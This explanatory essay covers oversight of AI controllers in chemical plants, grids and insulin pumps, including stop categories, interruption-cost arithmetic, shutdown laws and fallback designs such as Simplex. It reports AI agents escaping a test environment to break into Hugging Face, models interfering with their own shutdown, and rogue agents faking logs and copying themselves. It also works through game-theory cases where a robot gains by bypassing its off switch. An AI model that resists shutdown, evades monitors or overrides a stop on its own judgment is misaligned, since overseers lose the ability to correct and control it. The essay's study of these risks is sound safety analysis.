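# Overseeing AI systems that are costly to interrupt

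## What it means for an interruption to be costly

Oversight of an AI system usually includes the power to switch it off. Some AI systems, however, run inside chemical plants, power grids, devices that dose patients and other processes where switching the system off does harm, whether or not it was misbehaving. Some people think a stop control must always work, whatever harm using it does. Others think a simpler controller should take over before the AI is switched off. A more cautious approach is to watch the system without intervening in the process. And some people expect that once a plant or a hospital depends on an AI system, nobody will keep a promise to shut it down.

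### Why cutting off a reactor can cause the release

Some chemical reactions give off heat, which speeds them up and makes them give off more heat. A controller manages such a reaction by reading the temperature and pressure in the vessel and continually adjusting a flow of cooling water, so that the water carries heat away as fast as the reaction makes it. Someone who fears that the contents will escape might cut the power to the controller, but the material already in the vessel would go on reacting. If the cooling valve then closes, or stays where it was while conditions change, the temperature climbs, the reaction accelerates and the pressure builds until the contents escape through a relief valve or a burst wall.

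*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how institutions halt dangerous machines, describes refineries and reactors as normally costly to interrupt. They hold material that is under pressure, at high temperature or in mid-reaction, and a halt that doesn't account for this can release all of it at once. Under American workplace law, even when a federal court orders a dangerous operation to cease, the operator may keep on the people it needs to shut down "in a safe and orderly manner".

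The reactor's controller is operational technology (OT), which the US standards institute NIST defines as "programmable systems or devices that interact with the physical environment". *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with eight other security agencies, adopts that definition. In a control loop, the basic unit of OT, a sensor takes a measurement, a controller compares it with a target, an actuator such as a valve or a motor moves, and the sensor measures again. AI can replace the controller, choose its targets, or advise the human operator who chooses them. AI's position matters because, as CISA warns, problems can grow before an operator notices them when AI acts on the process directly.

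A safe state is a condition in which the process can stay without causing harm. An escalator is in a safe state when it stands still. The reactor's safe state might be cold, at low pressure and empty, and reaching it takes time and working equipment. An aircraft's only safe state is on the ground, so the American order that grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 let aircraft already in the air finish their flights.

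Engineers call a design fail-safe if a failure stops the process in a safe state. Many plants build their automatic shutdown systems this way, so that a loss of power or signal drives the process towards the safe state. In 2017 attackers planted malware in the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant. Their tampering made the controllers fail, which shut the plant down, and Perez notes that investigators found the malware only because of this accidental shutdown. An automatic protective shutdown like this one is called a trip, and a trip that happens without a real hazard is a spurious trip.

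Where no safe state is close at hand, designers aim for a fail-operational design, which keeps the process running after a failure, though perhaps less well. This requires a fallback, meaning a simpler controller, an older model or a manual procedure that takes over when the AI stops running. The transfer of control from the AI to the fallback is called the handover.

The cost of interrupting an AI system depends at least as much on the available fallback as on the system itself. For example, an operator can switch off a learned controller and keep the plant running if conventional automation can take over, but otherwise switching off the controller shuts down the plant.

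Machine builders have long had a vocabulary for the manner of stopping. The standard IEC 60204-1, on the electrical equipment of machines, has three stop categories, which Schneider Electric, a maker of industrial controls, sets out in these terms:

- **Category 0** is the immediate removal of power from the actuators. It counts as an uncontrolled stop, since nothing steers the machine while it comes to rest.
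- **Category 1** is a controlled stop. The actuators keep their power until the machine has stopped, and then lose it.
- **Category 2** is a controlled stop after which the power stays on.

Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* explains that a robot arm may have all three stop categories; in a category 2 stop, the arm keeps to its planned path as it halts, and its drives stay powered. This is convenient for a pause between tasks, but according to *Stop Category*, a reference page from the sensor manufacturer wenglor, only categories 0 and 1 may be used for shutdown in the event of danger.

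The categories carry over to AI fairly well. Revoking all of an AI system's credentials at once resembles category 0. Letting the system stop its work in an orderly way and then revoking its credentials resembles category 1. Telling it to pause while it keeps its access resembles category 2, which the machinery standard gives a reason to distrust as an emergency measure.

### Where the cost comes from

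Interruption cost is the harm caused by stopping or pausing a system, whether or not the stop was warranted. Part of this harm comes from the transition from running to stopped. The reactor is one example, and an escalator is a milder one. An escalator's emergency stop is abrupt enough to injure riders, so operators use a gentler "glide stop" for ordinary halts.

A reasonable decision to shut down a machine can also be dangerous if the machine is part of what keeps a system safe. On 5 July 2013 an engineer parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and applied too few hand brakes to hold it. The air brakes held the rest of the weight, but they needed a running locomotive to supply them with air. That night the lead locomotive caught fire. Firefighters shut off its fuel and switched off the electrical breakers in its cab, as railway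 instructions directed. With no locomotive running, the air pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town and derailed, and forty-seven people died.

Lost function is a separate cost, and it accumulates for as long as the system is off. Where it is the main cost, even a perfectly smooth shutdown may be very costly. Perez gives a hypothetical case in which a misaligned AI agent controls a country's energy allocation and diverts power to its own computation, shutting down the desalination plants that supply most of the drinking water. After the agent is halted, capacity takes days to return, and the population has nothing else to drink in the meantime. Desalination has failed on this scale in practice. In early September 2026, a bloom of cyanobacteria shut down most of Israel's desalination capacity.

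The slowest source of cost to appear is the loss of staff's ability to work without the system. An operator who last adjusted valves by hand four years ago may no longer be able to do it, and a newer colleague may never have learned. CISA calls this skill erosion and lists it among the risks of AI in operational technology, because staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. Unlike the other costs, this one grows while everything is going well. A plant's AI can be easy to stop in the first year of a deployment and costly to stop in the fifth, even though the AI hasn't changed and nobody decided to accept the difference.

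### Four kinds of stop

How hard it is to stop something also depends on how many people and machines the stop involves. Perez distinguishes four kinds.

An escalator is simple to stop. Anyone nearby can see the hazard, anyone may press the stop button, and pressing it is generally safe. Even so, there is no guarantee that someone will press it. In February 2026, a man fell at the foot of an escalator in a station near Boston and his shirt caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and he died ten days later.

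A process plant needs a sequenced stop, in which trained people and protective equipment shut it down in a set order. The designers have to work out that order beforehand, because there is no time to do so during an emergency. The protection comes in layers. An operator first responds to an alarm. If that fails, an automatic system of sensors, logic and shutdown valves acts when a measurement crosses its threshold. Relief valves and physical containment back up that system.

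Stopping one train on a railway changes what the trains behind it can safely do, so the person who sees the danger is often not the person who should decide whether to stop. On current carriages, a passenger alarm applies the brakes if the train is standing at a platform. Between stations, it only alerts the driver, who may continue to the next platform, where people can get off safely.

Agentic AI plans and carries out tasks through software tools with little human involvement. The developer who builds the model, the deployer who runs it in a plant, grid, hospital or service, and the company that owns the servers can each stop part of the system, but none of them can stop all of it alone. A halt also leaves behind tasks the system has already scheduled and instructions it has already sent. Perez adds that a capable agent, unlike the older technologies, can work against the stop. Some of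 these problems can be addressed by revoking the credentials of the conventional program that turns the model's output into action, which works whatever the model produces.

These kinds overlap, and an AI agent running a chemical plant would combine at least two of them. Revoking the agent's credentials is the right move if it resists interruption, but doing so without preparation in the middle of a reaction is close to cutting the plant's power. Much of the disagreement over oversight comes from people who are thinking only about agents that resist or only about processes that are unsafe to stop suddenly.

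### When stopping is worth it

A small calculation shows what interruption cost does to the decision. Let *p* be the probability that continuing leads to serious harm, *L* the size of that harm, and *C* the cost of the interruption, in the same units as *L*. Continuing costs *pL* on average. Stopping costs *C* for certain. Stopping is therefore the cheaper choice when

*pL* > *C*, that is, when *p* > *C*/*L*.

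The ratio *C*/*L* is the stop threshold, the probability of serious harm above which stopping costs less than continuing. Suppose *L* is 100. If stopping costs 1, the threshold is 1%, and even a fairly weak suspicion justifies a halt. If stopping costs 20 and the danger is the same, the threshold is 20%, and an operator who believes there is a 10% chance of serious harm should, on this arithmetic, keep the system running.

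The sources of cost fit into the same calculation. Suppose the transition costs 0.5 and each hour of lost function costs another 0.5. If a fallback is running within an hour, *C* is 1. If the staff can no longer run the process without the AI and restoring service takes 39 hours, *C* is 20. These numbers are illustrative, and real outages do not cost the same amount every hour. In this example, the loss of a manual skill can raise the threshold from 1% to 20% even though the AI has not changed.

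This also matters for shutdown commitments, which are promises, rules or plans to stop an AI system under a stated condition. Suppose a deployer promises in the first year to stop the system if the probability of serious harm passes 1%, and *C* then rises from 1 to 20. If the probability is between 1% and 20%, keeping the promise is now worse than breaking it, at least ignoring the value of being a deployer who keeps promises.

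The rule assumes that a stop prevents all of *L*, which is often false. If it prevents only a share *s*, the threshold becomes *C*/(*sL*). With *C* at 20 and *L* at 100, a stop that averts half the harm has a threshold of 40%. If it averts only a fifth, the threshold reaches 100%, and no evidence would be enough to justify stopping. The desalination case comes close to this once the plants are down, as does a distributed system in which halting one site leaves the activity running at another. The rule also assumes that *p* is known. In practice, people in a control room may be unable to tell a 0.5% risk from a 2% risk, which makes a low threshold hard to apply.

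### Where AI is in control today

Most industrial AI still only advises human operators. In November 2026, the chemical company Evonik described COMPAS, a system in use at its sites in Marl and Antwerp. Its engineers simulated more than a million operating scenarios, trained models to reproduce the results in fractions of a second, and put the recommendations on a dashboard. Steam consumption per unit of product fell by around 6% in the first applications. The operator makes the final decision, so if the dashboard fails, the plant keeps running at somewhat greater expense.

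Electricity grids look similar. Khuhro, who works for the vendor, reports in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* (2026) that AI agents at the California grid operator analyse more than 500 requests for next-day equipment outages in under eight minutes each night, and that human reviewers keep final authority. However, reviewing outage requests is very different from opening circuit breakers.

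AI that acts is rarer, and the best-documented case is a controller for a distillation column at the Yokkaichi plant of Japan's ENEOS Materials. Operators there used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady and make use of waste heat, because conventional automation could not do it well. The equipment maker Yokogawa trained the controller on a simulator of the plant using reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error against a score. For six months operators reviewed the controller's suggestions and manually entered the ones they accepted. Then, in January and February 2022, it ran the valves itself for 35 days without a manual takeover. Yokogawa (2023) announced its formal adoption after almost a year of field testing. *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Control Global article sponsored by Yokogawa,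 reports that by 2026 the controller had been in use for more than four years and used about 40% less steam than manual control.

ENEOS deliberately kept the cost of interruption low. Fixed limits constrain the controller, the plant's alarms and automatic shutdowns remain active, and operators can switch the AI off and return to conventional control. The company's manager told Control Global that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a plant employee recalls that several operators called during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. They have since become comfortable with it, which is good for the deployment, but people also get out of practice this way.

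Larger systems have followed. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone* reports that several coordinated agents of the same type directly control acid gas removal at the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, which introduced them in three phases and connected them to its existing safety functions. The plant has cut its use of steam and of amine, the solvent that absorbs the acid gas, by 10–15%, according to Cook (2025).

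Honeywell's Experion Cognition platform both makes recommendations and takes automated decisions on the operator's behalf (Honeywell, 2026). Honeywell introduced it in June after a live trial at a petrochemical complex in Abu Dhabi. In pilots, it made predictions an average of 5 to 10 minutes before alarm incidents. Honeywell markets it partly as a way for less experienced staff to run a plant with knowledge comparable to that of the experienced operators who are retiring. If customers use it that way, staff will depend on the platform for knowledge they lack, and switching it off will be more costly than it is at Yokkaichi. CISA advises plant owners to limit AI's active control where no human is in the loop, and says that large language models "almost certainly" should not be used for safety decisions in OT.

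Outside the process industries, Google in 2018 let a learned controller set data-centre cooling directly instead of only giving advice. Operators could return to ordinary rules at any time. Automated insulin delivery has brought automatic control furthest into daily life. A sensor under the skin reports glucose every few minutes, and an algorithm adjusts a pump. Most products use conventional control mathematics, not a large trained model. If the algorithm drops out, the pump can return to dose rates that the patient and doctor chose in advance, but if the pump itself stops, a person with type 1 diabetes can become dangerously ill within hours.

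## The case for a stop control that always works

### A remedy that needs no diagnosis

The main argument for a stop control that always works is that operators can switch a system off without knowing what went wrong. Engineers can list many of a pump's faults before anyone installs it, such as a leaking seal or an overheating motor, each with its own warning sign and repair. They have no such list for a system that learned its behaviour from data, because nobody wrote that behaviour down. Its operators may see valves moving strangely long before anyone can explain why, and retraining the model or tightening its limits requires some idea of the cause.

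A reliable stop control lets people act before they know the cause of a problem. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Perez, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. If Hugging Face had needed that explanation before it could act, the agents would have had those four days to continue.

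People who hold this view accept that some stops do serious harm, but they argue that this is no reason to lack a stop control. The stop threshold supports this argument. Suppose again that the possible harm *L* is 100 and the interruption cost *C* is 20, so the threshold is 20%. On an ordinary day, the probability of serious harm is far below that, and nobody should use the control. On a day when the operators put the probability at 60%, the expected loss is 60 if they continue and 20 if they stop, so using the control reduces it by 40. With a higher *C*, stopping is justified less often, but the control is still useful unless *C* is greater than any harm it could prevent.

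This assumes that the control does nothing on all the other days, but it can go off by accident or be used by the wrong person. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. Forging a stop command would be a way to attack a chemical plant. A control that "always works" must therefore work only for authorized people. Perez argues that the equipment that checks and carries out commands should be independent of the agent, so that the agent can't disable it or decide whether to obey a valid command.

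The control also has to exist before anyone needs it. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) looked at the tools governments would need for a coordinated halt to AI development and deployment, and found that most plans rely on tools that don't yet have working prototypes. Stopping an AI controller at a single plant is much simpler, but a bypass around it is still far easier to install before the plant starts up than during an emergency.

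### Whether the system would let itself be stopped

An off switch is of little use if the machine it controls can disable it. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues asked when a machine would have a reason to leave its switch enabled. In their game, a robot aims to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It can bypass the human and act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

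Suppose a robot with an off switch gives its plan a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Being off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot waits for the human to decide, and the human knows which case it is, the human will allow the good plan and stop the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot does better by leaving the switch working because the human's decision reflects information the robot lacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with a rational human, waiting is never the worse choice, and is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the plan is good or bad.

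The result holds only if the robot is unsure and the human chooses well. As the robot becomes more certain, it has less reason to wait. If the human often chooses badly, the robot may do better by ignoring the switch. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child a big red off switch.

The original game values being off at 0, but in a plant it might be worth −8. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8, only slightly more than the 2 from acting at once. If the human also stops one good plan in ten by mistake, the value of waiting falls to about 1.7, and the robot does better by bypassing the switch. With the same error rate but no loss from stopping, waiting would be worth 5.4. In this example, a machine that is trying to help has the least reason to defer when stopping causes a loss and operators sometimes make mistakes.

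A system that keeps learning while it runs may learn to avoid being interrupted. Reinforcement learning rewards a system for good results, and an interruption cuts the reward short. If operators step in every time a controller opens a certain valve wide, the controller might, for example, learn to disable the stop button. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) defines safe interruptibility as, roughly, the property that a system doesn't learn to prevent interruptions or to seek them. Some common learning methods, such as Q-learning, already have this property. Q-learning estimates what each action would be worth if the best available actions followed it, so a forced stop doesn't lower the estimate. Sarsa, another method, lacks the property because it learns from the actions that actually followed, including forced ones, but Orseau and Armstrong showed that a small change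 fixes this.

Orseau and Armstrong's result removes one way a system could come to resist being switched off, but the system could still work out from its goals that this would interfere with them. The result also assumes that the operator's red button has "a safer situation" to lead the agent into, which matters a great deal in a plant.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley asked whether a useful agent can be indifferent to its shutdown button. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out Thornley's first theorem, which concerns an agent that can make someone more or less likely to press the button. Suppose the agent values running at 100 and being off at 0, and the chance of a press is 10%. Cutting that chance to 2% would raise its expected value from 90 to 98, so the agent will do so if it can. An agent that would rather be off will try to get someone to press the button. The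 other two theorems make the problem harder to avoid. An agent that distinguishes finely enough between outcomes to be useful will often have a preference about whether the button is pressed, and an agent that gives enough weight to the future will accept losses now to control the button later.

By this argument, even an agent with good goals can resist being switched off when the interruption would cause harm. For example, an insulin controller whose only goal is the patient's health might correctly predict that switching it off would harm the patient. On Thornley's assumptions, it would then try to keep the button from being pressed.

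Thorstad accepts most of the assumptions for the sake of argument but questions one, that the agent cares only about what happens and not about whether it tampered with the button to get there. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something foul it has found on a walk but drops it when he tells it to. An agent could similarly prefer to keep running unless someone asks it to stop. Thornley's theorem doesn't rule out such an agent, so it is better read as a warning about which designs to avoid than as proof that no one can build an agent that stops when asked.

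In tests, some models have interfered with their own shutdown to finish a task. In a running plant, it can be hard to tell a true warning about the harm of stopping from resistance, because the controller may be reading hundreds of sensors that the operator has no time to check. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the original game to cases where each side knows things the other doesn't. Giving either side more information can make the AI wait for the human more often or less often, so better instruments in the control room won't necessarily make the AI more likely to defer.

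### Putting the stop command first

A developer might try to make an agent stop on command by rewarding obedience. Suppose obeying a stop command earns the agent 100 points and each finished task earns 40. The agent will obey if disobeying would let it finish only one or two tasks, but three tasks earn 120 points, so it would then score higher by evading the command. A bigger bonus only raises the number of tasks needed for evasion to score higher. An infinite bonus fails because every obedient plan then scores infinity, so the scores no longer distinguish good work from bad.

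*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proposes ranking the two goals instead of adding them up. The agent first compares its options by whether they obey the command, and looks at the tasks only to break ties. This is called lexical priority, because a dictionary orders words by the first letter before considering the second. No number of finished tasks can outweigh a disobeyed stop command, and among obedient plans the agent still picks the one that does best on the tasks. Benavoli and colleagues leave the question of how to build this into a real system to future work.

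Under lexical priority, the agent no longer weighs *C* against *L*. It can warn that a stop would ruin a batch or endanger a patient, but if the operator insists, it stops. Supporters of a reliable stop want this because an agent that may overrule a stop for good reasons may also overrule one for bad reasons. The drawback is that every mistaken stop command also takes effect.

Benavoli and colleagues argue that obeying a stop command is acceptable provided "the surrounding infrastructure can handle the resulting transition to a safe state". When someone switches off an aircraft's autopilot, a qualified pilot takes over, and where no human operator is available, engineers can have the system move to a fail-safe state. This condition is demanding because it moves the hard part of the problem from the agent to the pilots, valves and backup controllers around it.

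### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to writing this view into law. Article 14(4)(e) covers high-risk AI systems, which include safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The person overseeing such a system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". The provider, usually the developer, must build this in. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, most high-risk duties would apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as electricity supply and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

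Article 26(5) requires a deployer to suspend use of a high-risk system, and to tell the provider and the authorities, if it has reason to consider that the system may present a risk even when used according to its instructions. The article makes no exception for cases where suspension would do harm. Perez also points out that the deployer depends on the provider's instructions and has no independent way of finding the risks the duty covers. No public authority can order anyone to press the Article 14 stop button, although national authorities can have a dangerous system withdrawn or disabled.

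South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization lets the head of any central government agency request an "emergency shutdown" to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. Whoever receives the request must comply unless there is good cause not to. A plant operator might argue that a dangerous shutdown is good cause, though the article doesn't mention the possibility. Perez doubts that the power would work in an emergency, because so many agencies hold it and no dedicated body supports it. The minister responsible for technology can only recommend that developers build in the shutdown function.

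Under Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, which passed in December 2025 and took effect in March 2026, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and the authorities can require a suspension when necessary. For systems already running when the law took effect, the authorities can act even before an incident if they determine that the system risks causing serious harm. Those systems have 12 months to comply with the rest of the law, or 18 months in healthcare, education and finance.

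California's SB 1047, the most ambitious state proposal in the United States, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" of a model, its training and the derivatives under their control. It would also have required them to take into account the risk that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024. Montana's less demanding Right to Compute Act, which passed in 2025, requires deployers to write a risk management policy when AI controls critical infrastructure.

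Perez surveyed forty instruments that govern AI, including laws, standards and developers' own safety frameworks, and found binding stop requirements in seven. Only three cover stopping a system while it is running: the EU AI Act, Korea's informatization law and Vietnam's law. The other four, two of them Chinese, one Korean and one Californian, apply to a service or to someone's use of it. For example, China's 2023 rules require providers to stop generating illegal content.

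For a process that is costly to interrupt, the omissions in the seven matter more than their small number. None of them sets the order of steps in a stop, which in a process plant can determine whether the stop is safe. None fully specifies what to preserve or when operation may resume. None extends to the servers, processors or power supply that an agentic system depends on.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

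The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, covers these details more fully than any law in force. It would apply to a company that offers others access to an AI system if the company earns at least $500 million a year from the system and the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million. A controller trained for one distillation column would almost certainly not be covered. But an order to the developer of a large commercial model could cut off service to a plant or hospital that relies on it.

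Within 90 days of enactment, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to make rules requiring these companies to be able to do four things:

- stop the model from producing outputs
- end users' access to it
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use
- shut the system down

Companies would also have 15 days to report a covered incident. This could be sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, a system hiding its actions from a monitor, a wider loss of control, or unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million in damage.

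The next part of the bill is the most relevant to processes that are costly to interrupt. When making the rules, the Secretary must consider a graduated set of responses that fit the severity and urgency of the risk. A company might slow the system down, disable one capability, or suspend it before shutting it down completely. It might also move an operation that depends on the system to a backup or to an earlier version of the same system. The Secretary must also consider whether any of these steps could disrupt critical infrastructure. This is a good list, and the move to a backup is close to what a process engineer would ask for. But the Secretary only has to consider these options, and could make rules that don't require a backup.

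After a covered incident, the Secretary could order a company to take action in proportion to the incident. The bill lists the four basic capabilities as examples of what an order may include, but it doesn't list the move to a backup. It also doesn't repeat the duty to consider critical infrastructure, which would matter most at this point. The company would have to preserve the model and its records, confirm that it had carried out the order, and notify operators and users as far as practicable, but a hospital would have no guarantee of notice before its service stops.

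A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to decide, and no response would count as a refusal. The company could also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. Although five days is quick for a government department, it is a long time for a plant to wait. At the cost of 0.5 an hour from the earlier example, five days without a fallback would cost 60, compared with the harm of 100 that the stop was meant to prevent. Defying an order could bring a civil penalty of up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million a day for other violations.

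The sponsors of the kill switch bill, a Democrat and a Republican, argue that no current rule requires developers of powerful models to keep a working means of intervening (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). One supporter adds that developers who can shut down their agents will be able to sell them into higher-stakes markets. That is plausible for industry, where ENEOS kept the option of returning to conventional control when it let AI run its column. The U.S. House of Representatives received the bill on 23 July 2026. It was still in committee in mid-September, according to Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*, and Perez wrote in October that it had not become law.

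### Why cutting the power would be slow

If every other control fails, someone can still stop a small AI system by cutting its power. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, told Hall that a local cut-off switch is probably trivial to make, because "you literally unplug a cable". But *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Brown University, concludes that if a data centre's owner couldn't or wouldn't cut the power, neither federal nor state officials in the US could legally do so quickly.

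Colgan and colleagues use a deliberately ordinary example. A medium-sized firm adapts a leading model for commercial cyber operations and runs it in rented data-centre space. Over several weeks, the agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, while feeding the firm false logs. The original developer has no control over the adapted agent or the machines it runs on. Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses as a ladder and describe a way each step could fail.

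| Step | Who would act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect the problem | Developer, deployer | The system hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2. Disconnect it and revoke its credentials | Developer, cloud provider | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on other people's machines |
| 4. Shut down the data centre | Data-centre operator | The operator refuses, is out of reach or is compromised |
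| 5. Force a network disconnection | Internet and network companies | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are untested or unsuitable |
| 6. Cut the electricity | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent has computers abroad |

The last step, cutting the power, is also the least precise and the most costly. Officials would first have to find the right building, which is hard because running a model takes far less equipment than training one. If private firms wouldn't act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go through the courts. Data centres are also fail-operational by design, and backup power kept them running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. The same equipment would keep a rogue agent running after the authorities cut the grid supply. Colgan and colleagues add that cutting the power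 probably won't work if an agent can copy itself to new machines faster than officials can find it.

Some British politicians want to prepare for this. In May 2026, TechRound reported on an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems posing a catastrophic risk to essential services, national security or human life. Operators would have to take part in emergency exercises and install systems that could carry out a shutdown order. They would get notice where possible and could challenge a decision in the High Court. Eleven MPs backed the amendment, but the government did not. The exercises would address a weakness the Brown paper describes, which is that nobody knows how long an untested shutdown takes.

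Mark Nitzberg, who directs an AI research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall that data-centre chips could run only while they keep receiving a permission signal, perhaps every minute. Withholding the signal would then stop a system without anyone having to reach a switch. This is attractive for stopping a rogue agent, but it is worrying in a plant because a broken network link would also cut off the signal, causing a spurious trip unless a fallback was ready to take over.

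### When there is no safe state to stop in

The main objection to a stop duty is that it is meaningless unless someone has specified what state the stop should lead to. The EU Act requires a halt in a safe state but, as Perez notes, neither defines a safe state nor explains how to reach one. Its wording could also be seriously misunderstood, because it refers to the AI system coming to a halt, and a learned controller can halt while the reactor it was cooling heats up. A developer could show that the button stops the software every time without showing that the reactor stays safe.

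A supporter can reply that if a safe halt has to include the process, a system that can't reach one fails the requirement, and its developer shouldn't be allowed to sell it for that use. The Act also makes developers document their oversight measures before sale, which would be a natural time to define the safe state. On this reading, the stop duty keeps AI out of a plant until someone has worked out how to remove it, so this is settled before the plant comes to depend on the AI. I find that reading more sensible, but the Act doesn't clearly require it, and an inspector would have little to check a developer's definition against.

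The safe state is hard to specify because it changes with the condition of the process. A reactor that is cold and empty can lose its controller without harm, but the same reactor halfway through a batch may need cooling water for hours. A useful duty to provide a stop control would therefore require the developer and deployer to name a safe state for each operating condition, the equipment needed to reach it, and how long that takes. Process plants already plan their shutdowns in roughly this way.

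The objection defeats a duty merely to install a button, but not the case for a reliable stop. It also shows that people have to decide exactly what the button stops, since switching off an insulin pump's algorithm is much safer than switching off the pump.

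## The case for a fallback that takes over first

Operators need a reactor to stay cool and care much less about which controller cools it. People who favour a fallback therefore argue that the priority is to keep the process running safely, with a simpler system always ready to take over so that operators can remove the AI at any moment. Pressing the stop button would then hand control to the simpler system instead of leaving the reactor without a controller.

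A good fallback keeps the stop threshold low, at 1% instead of 20% in the earlier example, so operators can act on a suspicion and investigate afterwards. It also gives a helpful robot less reason to bypass its off switch. If a fallback raises the value of being off from −8 to −1 in the off-switch game, waiting for the human is worth about 4.9, compared with 2 for acting at once, even if the human makes the same mistakes.

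### How a simple controller can supervise a complex one

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. Its inventors wanted plants to be able to try new software without stopping, even if the software had errors. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory that turned down a proven improvement because the last attempt to change its control code had shut down the whole process. To demonstrate Simplex, the inventors had a computer balance an upright pendulum and invited the audience to put bugs into the controller while it ran. The bugs could not make the balancing worse than it had been under the original controller.

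Lui Sha set out the general principle in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008), whose dissertation Sha supervised, describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

The simplest example, from Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008), is sorting a list. Suppose a programmer has a slow sorting program that she has proved correct and a fast one too complicated to prove correct. She lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any. When it finishes, a short check tests whether the list is in order. If the list is out of order or late, the slow program sorts it instead. The output is always correct, even if the fast program has bugs, and usually arrives quickly.

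Controlling a reactor is harder because there may be no way to check whether a command to a valve is correct. Sha argues that it is enough to check that a simple controller could still handle the process after the command. A Simplex system therefore has a complex controller that nobody has to trust, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a verified switch that lets the complex controller's commands through only while the simple one could still take over.

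The Boeing 777 works in roughly this way. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, and its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years when Sha wrote. Sha says that to get the benefit of both controllers, the 777 should stay within the range of conditions in which the older control laws can keep it stable.

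Engineers now use the name runtime assurance for the wider family of designs that check an unverified controller's commands while the system is running and replace or modify the unsafe ones. The unverified controller can be a person. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe a student F-16 pilot who passed out during a hard turn over Arizona in May 2016. His aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. This fallback can perform only one manoeuvre, so it could not fly a mission.

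Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose the same arrangement for machines that use large general-purpose models. They describe it as separating capability from authority. Developers can make the model as capable as they like, but it controls the machine only while a monitor finds that the safety conditions hold. For a small violation, the system might block a single action, and for a serious one it would hand control to the fallback. Because the switch doesn't depend on how the model works, a deployer can retrain the model without redoing the safety proof. Hobbs and colleagues caution that this arrangement adds to confidence in the main controller but doesn't replace that confidence.

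### Where the switch has to act

*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) defines a state as recoverable if the fallback can take over in that state and keep the process safe from then on. The set of all such states, called the recoverable set, is smaller than the set of states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles an hour. It hasn't hit anything, but no driver or computer can prevent the crash. At that speed, which is 44.7 metres a second, a car that can slow by 8 metres a second every second needs about 125 metres to stop, so an automatic brake must act at least that far from the wall.

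The same reasoning applies to a reactor. In this illustrative example, the contents become dangerous at 180°C, and in the worst case the temperature rises by 2°C a second. Detecting the problem takes 3 seconds, switching takes 1, and the extra cooling takes another 8 to have an effect. The temperature can rise for 12 seconds before the fallback does any good, so control must pass to it by

180 − 2 × 12 = 156°C.

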